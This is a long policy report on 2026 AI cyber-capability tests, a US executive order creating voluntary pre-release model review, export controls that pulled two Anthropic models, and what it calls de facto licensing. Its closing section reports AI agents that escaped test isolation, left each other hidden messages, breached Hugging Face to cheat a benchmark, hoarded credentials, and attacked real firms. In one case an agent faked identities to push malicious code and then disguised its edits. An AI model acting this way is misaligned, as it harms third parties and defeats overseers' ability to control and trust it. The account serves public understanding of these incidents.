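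By December the institute needed a harder network. Its staff spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike *The Last Ones*, has no deliberate way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers missed.

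| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the network to take much longer to breach.

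OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, and Zero Energy still had no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could endanger real systems but failed against fully hardened targets. Even so, it was no longer true that the models had beaten only a weak network with a planted route, which had been one of the main caveats in April.

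The institute's staff agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

Real attacks increased more slowly than test scores. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, months after a joint warning from the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies, software makers had issued patches at record rates but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with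 attackers using cheap open models and existing tools to exploit familiar weaknesses. Trump was therefore acting mostly on test results when he signed the order in June, and the attacks that followed relied little on the new exploit-writing skill that had caused the alarm.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 is the only part of the order that deals with models before their release. It describes a procedure in four steps:

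1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for them.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
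3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can refuse at any point without a penalty. In this section of the order, Trump gave officials no power to stop a release, however badly a model does on the test, and did not say what should happen after a bad result.

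According to the text in the Federal Register, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, not when it is released to the public, as news reports often said. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. If they needed two months to patch their systems, the public could wait three months in total. Sacks's claim that companies would lose no time therefore depends on how officials run the trusted-partner stage.

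The threshold may also cover more models than Sacks expected. He said officials had agreed to apply the order only to a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos's, and not to routine updates. But the order's text describes a fixed level of capability. If the NSA set that level at Mythos's ability in April, most leading American models would probably exceed it within a year, including many only slightly better than their predecessors. Officials could avoid this by raising the threshold, since Trump told them to "maintain" the test as well as develop it.

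Nobody outside the government can easily check such choices, because the test is secret. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but he worried that the NSA director could use this discretion against companies the government dislikes, such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026). The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so early access to a model that writes exploits could help it attack. The order's stated purpose is defense, but a security agency has more reason to want this capability than to want a model that discriminates between job applicants.

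Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a license. The government keeps its powers under other laws, however, and a company may still decide that refusing a voluntary request would be unwise.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and covered more dangers, but it required only information about companies' tests, whereas Trump asked for the model itself before other partners received it. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something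 it hastily dismantled".

### Two imaginary models

As an invented example of a trigger based only on hacking, suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on both hacking and biology, and the classified threshold is a hacking score of 70.

| | Hacking score | Biology score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 20 | Yes |
| Model B | 40 | 90 | No |

The order covers any model with a hacking score of at least 70. Biology scores do not count, so the order would not cover Model B even if it scored 100 in biology.

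A hypothetical Model A can write exploits for a hospital's servers but gives poor advice about pathogens. Its developer asks the NSA whether the model qualifies under the executive order and learns that it does. The developer can then offer the government up to 30 days of access. Software companies and infrastructure operators may then get early access to look for flaws.

Model B gives a skilled biologist excellent help with a dangerous virus but can barely break into a practice computer. The NSA decides that the order doesn't cover it, and its developer can release it the same afternoon. The developer could still invite CAISI to test the model, since biosecurity is one of the areas CAISI works on, but the order gives public health agencies no early access and no role in choosing partners.

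Few leading general-purpose models will closely resemble Model B. If hacking skill comes from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic's researchers think, a general model that is very good at biology will probably also be good at hacking and qualify for that reason. Model B is more likely to be a specialized system trained on biological data. Biden's order covered such systems through a separate, lower computing threshold.

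A general model that qualifies because of its hacking ability might also go without a biological test, since the classified test measures only cyber capability and the order lets the developer and the government agree to restrict how officials use the model.

### A wider or narrower definition

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the order but argued that it should cover more. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, includes a proposal by their colleague Theo Bearman to extend it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and to the ability to speed up AI research autonomously. Bearman reasons that models may become dangerous in these areas too, and that a government that tests only for hacking will not detect the danger in advance.

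O'Brien wants the definition to include models that companies never plan to release. Developers use their strongest models internally first, often for months, and may keep some private because they are too dangerous to sell or useful for building the next model. The order lets a developer ask about any model "under development", but it counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from if the model will never be released.

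The case for a narrow definition is that hacking tests give clearer results than biological ones and that defenders can patch software within weeks. These are good reasons to start with hacking, but they do not show that officials should ignore a good biological test when they have one.

Limited capacity is a better argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review so many at once. They were discussing the 90-day draft, but a shorter period makes the shortage worse. Bearman himself notes that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. If officials had to cover five more subjects, they could end up testing all six superficially instead of testing one well.

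Opponents of regulation also fear that each new subject gives officials another reason to interfere. According to Lennett, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that open-ended orders could give officials control over other aspects of AI, including content. The White House made a similar argument for its own restraint, saying that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But testing whether a model helps with nerve agents has little to do with political speech, so this argument is stronger against a general safety review than against the IAPS proposal.

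Separating the two purposes of section 3 resolves much of the disagreement. Early access for software companies makes sense mainly for hacking, because they can use it to fix flaws in their software. Finding out what a model can do is just as useful for biology. Officials could have tested for both hacking and biology but limited the trusted-partner arrangement to hacking, which would have met most of Bearman's concern without delaying many more releases.

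### Who wanted the order

The first group wanted the order signed. Its best-known member was Bessent, who had shaped much of the White House's AI policy since Mythos appeared. Nguyen wrote in The Verge that the model had "spooked the national security apparatus". A Treasury secretary had a practical reason for concern, because an attack that stopped several large banks from making payments could become a financial crisis.

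Sacks and his allies opposed the draft, and their fear of licensing was plausible. Once most large developers take part, a developer that refuses will look reckless, and it may lose government contracts even if no law requires it to take part. Sacks and his allies could oppose the draft without denying that Mythos was dangerous, and Sacks had already said people should take the cyber threat seriously.

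Days before the canceled ceremony, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's political movement urged the president to make tests of advanced models mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the appeal to the pro-Trump movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Bannon's group could therefore support strong rules without sharing the AI safety movement's worldview, and Trump risked annoying some of his own voters if he did nothing.

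The companies did not all side with Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, and their leaders had been ready to attend the first ceremony. A government review can reassure customers, and a large company can afford the staff to handle it. Musk and Zuckerberg, who also ran companies that build advanced models, reportedly lobbied against the draft.

Someone close to the decision to cancel the order dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Yet the draft covered only cyber capability, was voluntary, expressly ruled out licensing, and did not mention loss of control or human extinction. The remark is some evidence against the idea that hacking remained a respectable concern because it was so far from arguments about catastrophe. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision, while Lennett reports it as Sacks's own view.

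The insult was about the policy. Most of the draft dealt with protecting computers, which few people consider a doomer cause, but it also gave the government a role in examining models before release. AI safety groups had asked for something like that for years. Their support, and Anthropic's role in raising the alarm, were apparently enough to make the plan suspect, even though it was based on an ordinary security concern.

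Hacking is a familiar threat, which gave the order some protection. The "doomer" label helped delay it for twelve days, but Trump then signed almost the same text. Nobody involved in the reported lobbying argued that AI-enabled hacking was imaginary. Officials could therefore accept that the danger was real while still fighting over whether a government review was a legitimate response. Hacking's distance from catastrophe was much more useful for establishing the danger than for justifying the review.

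### New evidence or fear of blame

Officials may also have acted to avoid blame. If an AI-enabled attack had shut down a large bank in the autumn of 2026, reporters would have pointed out that Vance and Bessent had discussed this danger with Anthropic's chief executive in the spring, and asked what they had done about it. Officials who expect that question have a reason to act even if they think an attack is unlikely.

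Politicians rarely admit to acting to avoid blame, so the case for this motive depends on their behavior. A new model brings both new evidence and a new warning that officials could be blamed for ignoring, so the timing of their response is consistent with either motive. The early call with technology executives slightly favors the view that officials were responding to the evidence, since it took place before the public had heard any warning. However, officials know that private briefings can leak, so they may have feared blame even then.

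The reaction abroad also suggests that officials acted on evidence more than fear of blame. Bloomberg reports that the Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks about Mythos on April 10 and that the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Central bankers in Ottawa and London also worry about blame, but they had no part in American arguments over AI regulation and still thought the model worth an urgent meeting.

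The treatment of GPT-5.5, however, suggests that test results did not determine policy. Its results were similar to those of Mythos, yet the reported requests to limit access concerned Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos with a prominent public warning, which would have made inaction look worse. The later finding that Mythos was clearly better at writing exploits may justify the difference, but most of that evidence came out after officials had reacted.

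New evidence does not explain why Trump reversed himself in the twelve days between the cancellation and the signing. Cheng and colleagues published new measurements of exploit writing on May 22, but they mainly confirmed what the company had reported in April. Fear of blame may explain the reversal a little better. By publicly canceling such a mild plan, Trump had made himself easy to blame for the next big attack, and the cut from 90 days to 30 let him change his mind without appearing to give in. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that Bessent's group kept pushing and won a compromise.

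A voluntary review would suit an official who wanted to be able to show after an attack that they had acted, because it is visible and takes little effort. It would equally suit an official who believed the evidence but disliked regulation, so the form of the order does not show which motive was behind it.

The absence of biological weapons from section 3 is a better test of the two motives. An engineered pandemic would bring a president far more blame than a stolen database, so if officials had acted only from fear of blame for the worst disaster they could imagine, they would have included biological weapons. They chose hacking, for which they had a recent demonstration, confirmed by a foreign government's testers, and a specific list of things to fix. Fear of blame probably added to the pressure to sign, but only once that evidence existed, because voters are unlikely to punish a government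 for ignoring a warning they have never heard or would not have believed.

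## How voluntary review came to restrict releases

In an order on June 2, 2026, Trump invited AI developers to submit their most capable models for review and stated in section 3(c) that the order created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license for two models it had already released. By the end of the month, OpenAI was waiting for officials to let it offer its newest model to the public.

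Critics called this licensing, while officials went on calling the system voluntary. The terms can be defined fairly exactly:

- Voluntary review: officials examine a model before release because the developer lets them. The developer can decline, or release the model against their advice, and the government does nothing to it in return.
- Licensing: a law or regulation forbids release without official permission.
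- De facto licensing: no law requires permission, but a developer that goes ahead without it can expect the government to stop the release or punish the company by other means.

A cooperative developer behaves in much the same way under all three, so its cooperation is poor evidence of which one it faces. The distinction depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. Losing some official goodwill isn't enough to make a request count as licensing, because then almost any government request would.

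### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards. They also approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

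Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon", while Anthropic said weaker models already on the market could produce the same results.

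At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

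Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the model away from Americans too. That is hard to prove, but one official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

If officials wanted to give defenders time, the restrictions were a clumsy way to do it, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5. More than 80 security executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end, and Ferren warned that the government was wasting its chance to harden American networks. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining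 controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the June 30 letter, which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The company had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It separately announced that it would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

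So an official has now put in writing a possible consequence for Anthropic of leaving the voluntary review. If the company stopped showing officials its new models, Lutnick could treat that as a broken promise.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

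Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that both models carried an unacceptable risk of this. The regulation is an awkward basis for barring all foreigners, since it concerns only the intelligence services of certain countries.

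It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends text and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

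The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the same rules, a company can release the machine-readable version of a program to a foreigner in the United States, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein instead suggests treating a model's answers as controlled technology when they would help someone build a cyberweapon, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

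Rozenshtein still considers the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the customer no longer needed a court to restore its access.

This episode is evidence against the idea that officials acted on hacking because suitable laws already existed. The existing laws worked well against hackers and for defending federal networks, but Lutnick had to interpret one of them very broadly to control a developer.

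### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected revenge because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using those models, according to the R Street Institute. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company before. Anthropic was challenging the label in a federal appeals court when Lutnick's letter arrived.

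Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the suspicion worse by celebrating the letter, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried him was unique to one developer, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

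Some evidence suggests that officials were not trying to hurt Anthropic. Reuters' source says they had approved Fable 5's release days earlier. The alarm came from Amazon, which had little to gain from Anthropic's ruin because it had invested in the company and supplied it with computing power. Amazon's contact in the government was Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), where a source calls him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. Bessent had been worried about Mythos and the banks since April.

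Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said none had to.

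Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones and found both extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable, but the government has not published CAISI's assessment.

Most likely the officials' fear was real, and the February dispute made them quicker to assume the worst about Anthropic and less patient when it refused. The refusal probably mattered at least as much, since officials turned to export law only after asking the company to act voluntarily. Anthropic is the only developer known to have refused such a request, and it lost both models within days of releasing them.

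### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect them to approve each customer. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. The day before, Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

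The next day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, though Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company accepted the limits as the fastest path to wide availability but did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that officials had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

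A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for browser flaws, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview and used about a third as much output. But it did not build a complete working exploit by itself when OpenAI tested it on Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI also reported broad improvements in biology, but the government's reported concern was hacking.

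Officials did not follow the procedure in Trump's order, because the classified test it relies on was not due until August. Without a threshold to apply, Lutnick and the two White House offices decided case by case.

There is no report that anyone threatened OpenAI, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that the company noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future model. That is plausible, but OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12, so fear of a similar letter cannot be the whole reason it cooperated. That fear may explain why the company accepted much tighter limits than it had expected.

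Kessler came closest to saying officially what would happen to a developer that refused. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer does not follow the process in Trump's order. He did not promise to use those tools against every developer that refused. Still, a developer that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has good reason to think it needs permission, which amounts to de facto licensing.

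The limits on GPT-5.6 also weaken the case that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. Timothy Lee argued at the time, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), that the request to OpenAI showed Anthropic had not been singled out. OpenAI was on much better terms with the government and had signed its own Pentagon contract for classified work during Anthropic's dispute, yet officials still delayed its release by about two weeks.

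However, the government treated Anthropic more harshly. It talked to OpenAI and then made a request, but it sent Anthropic a legal order on a Friday evening. Two cases are too few to show whether this was because of the February quarrel or because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't. Fable 5 was also already on sale, and withdrawing a product disrupts its customers far more than delaying one.

### The August framework

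In early August officials finished the voluntary framework the order called for but did not publish it. The framework does not cover open-weight models after their release, but outsiders can only guess at most of its other terms. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that it was still unpublished in mid-October and asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments.

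Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, and its results are some of the best public evidence of how well those models can hack. If the framework stopped developers from sharing models with such bodies, outsiders would have to rely more on what the companies and the US government chose to publish.

Outsiders don't know what rules the framework sets for a developer that refuses review. It may contain no penalty, since Trump's order asked for a voluntary arrangement. But Kessler described his bureau's "tools" a few weeks before officials finished the framework, and export law still applies even if a separate document calls review voluntary. Unless officials have promised in the framework not to use export controls against developers that refuse, refusing probably carries the same risk as it did in July.

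The secrecy also creates a problem for developers who want to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, complained in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026) explains that this included officials, who did not seem to know what would make them comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. The August framework may have settled this for the companies that have seen it, but it doesn't help a new company that has not.

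### Reversal, licensing or rule by discretion

Ferren, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that the arrival of Mythos produced a "remarkable about-face" from aggressive deregulation to a more risk-conscious policy. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule that put the parameters of advanced models under export control, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department was claiming power over even the use of a model. Biden's reporting rules had not let officials stop a release, and by late June some people in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

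The reversal covered only a small number of very capable models, though. Officials were still trying to override state AI laws in June 2026, and nothing in their treatment of Anthropic or OpenAI suggests a new interest in discrimination or consumer protection. Their move toward caution was also uneven. Ferren describes a second shift, from spreading access among defenders to restricting it, after reports that unauthorized people had used restricted models and that some safeguards had failed.

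Adam Conner makes the fullest case that this was licensing in practice, in *Lawfare* and for the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. The events of June and July support him. Anthropic got its models back in stages as Lutnick approved each one, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad release. Kessler's testimony identifies the consequence for refusing. Without that consequence, these could have been two cases of ordinary cooperation.

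Conner has less evidence for the period after July. Both of his main cases come from a single month, when officials had no agreed procedure and a model had just alarmed them. OpenAI described the arrangement at that time as a short-term step. If officials had later let a developer ignore the review and release a comparable model, "licensing" would be too strong a word for the lasting arrangement. There is no public record of such a case, but it is hard to know whether any developer has tried while the framework remains secret.

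Calling this a license may also be too generous. A driver applying for a license knows what the test covers and can retake it, but Anthropic had no published criteria to meet, and the June 30 letter gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal if Lutnick changes his mind.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump's order was not a change of direction. It describes a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion, avoids formal rulemaking and the courts, allies with powerful companies, and controls access to things others need. The essay appeared on June 8, four days before Lutnick's letter, so later events are a fair test of its argument.

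The essay predicted the government's method well. Lutnick made policy through private letters to one company and gave trusted partners access before others. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, later complained that the government was increasingly acting through such letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. But the essay also predicted that large companies would join willingly because they would gain from the arrangement, and that a permit system without a plausible basis in law would quickly fail in court. Anthropic gained nothing from the events of June 12, and it obeyed within hours after Lutnick found a law he could at least cite. The essay also warned that officials might keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely, but GPT-5.6 reached the public in 13 days.

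These readings conflict less than they seem to. Officials reversed their policy on the most capable models, used methods they already preferred, and ended up with something close to licensing, at least for a while. A preference for discretion can't explain why they chose to act on hacking, because a president can use discretion on any subject, but it may have made hacking a more attractive subject. National security law lets officials act immediately, in private and on classified evidence, which would be much harder with a policy on biased hiring software.

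### The objection about arbitrary power

Libertarians and much of the industry worry that if a government can set aside its own promises whenever security is at stake, it can call almost anything a security problem. The R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's speech in Paris, argues that Lutnick created a standing tool that any administration could use against any company it finds inconvenient, without having to show harm. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned before the order that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. Those might start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say, as in China.

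The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares this fear. It describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. No one has reported anything like this, but officials don't have to justify their choice of partners publicly, so voters might never find out.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set by law, transparent and based on technical facts. But it warned that recalling every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards would essentially stop new releases across the industry. This is a serious objection to the standard Lutnick seemed to apply, because perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present.

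The administration says it acted on evidence about particular models. Kessler said officials make their own assessments, and the source who spoke to Axios denied that the government was tightening control in general. Officials also say developers should follow the process in Trump's order. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they acted on a whim, and the request to OpenAI supports it. But it does not answer the charge of arbitrary power, because an honest official and a vindictive one could both claim that a secret assessment justified the decision.

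Officials could address much of the objection without revealing anything useful to hackers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that they keep the test classified but publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could put models above a stated technical level on its public control list, which would at least treat rival companies alike. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

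## When an AI model hacks without being told to

The June order, the export-control letter to Anthropic and the federal hacking laws all assume that a person wants to break into something and an AI model might help. In the summer of 2026, however, AI companies and a British government institute reported that their models had attacked organizations that nobody had asked them to attack.

A model can take part in an attack in three ways:

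- A person uses it to attack someone, as Chinese hackers used Claude in 2025.
- A person tells it to attack one target, usually a practice system, and it attacks others as well.
- It attacks something in the course of a task that has nothing to do with hacking.

The 2025 idea of demonstrable risk clearly covers a person who attacks with a model's help, but only partly covers a model that goes beyond its target. A tester can show that a model can break into a bystander's network, but that reveals little about whether it will do so unprompted. When a model breaks into a computer during ordinary research, the damage is still a cybersecurity matter, so Lutnick's phrase could stretch to include it. But officials drew up their list with hostile people in mind, and no hostile person is involved in such a case.

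### The breach at Hugging Face

The largest of the breaches began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. It ran as many separate agents, each of which had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

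Agents had been getting around both limits since May, when the model was still in training. They left messages for each other in a shared software store and found a way to reach the internet through it. After the store broke down in early July, security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were online again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

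Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered its role on July 19 and disclosed it on July 21.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Most agents already had the hidden answer, but they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it. They went on attacking for days, which had no effect on their scores.

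This explanation is fairly mundane and involves no hostility to anyone. But some agents also dropped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. People who worry about loss of control have long predicted this, because access and resources help with almost any goal. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the agents carried on. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

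### Four breaches by Claude

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations, according to the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

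| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence against this |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Decided the internet was a replica, and stopped when it found out otherwise |
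| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed the exercise included it |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic changed its interpretation of these cases. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning referred to the targets as simulated. Its researchers then re-ran the Mythos 5 case from several points, varying the evidence that the target was real. Stronger hints hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

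Anthropic now attributes the attacks to misalignment, meaning that the model behaved in ways its developers did not want. The two faults it names are recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

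Sacks objected that researchers had worked to get the result of the blackmail experiment. That objection does not apply to these breaches, because nobody was trying to provoke them. It applies somewhat to the 80% figure, since Anthropic built the simulation to recreate the conditions in which things had gone wrong. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave this way when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack.

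### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute had given its models internet access on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The institute had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It wanted to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of the attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its reviewer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code. On July 28 an alarm went off, and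 staff ended all the tests within an hour. They have found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

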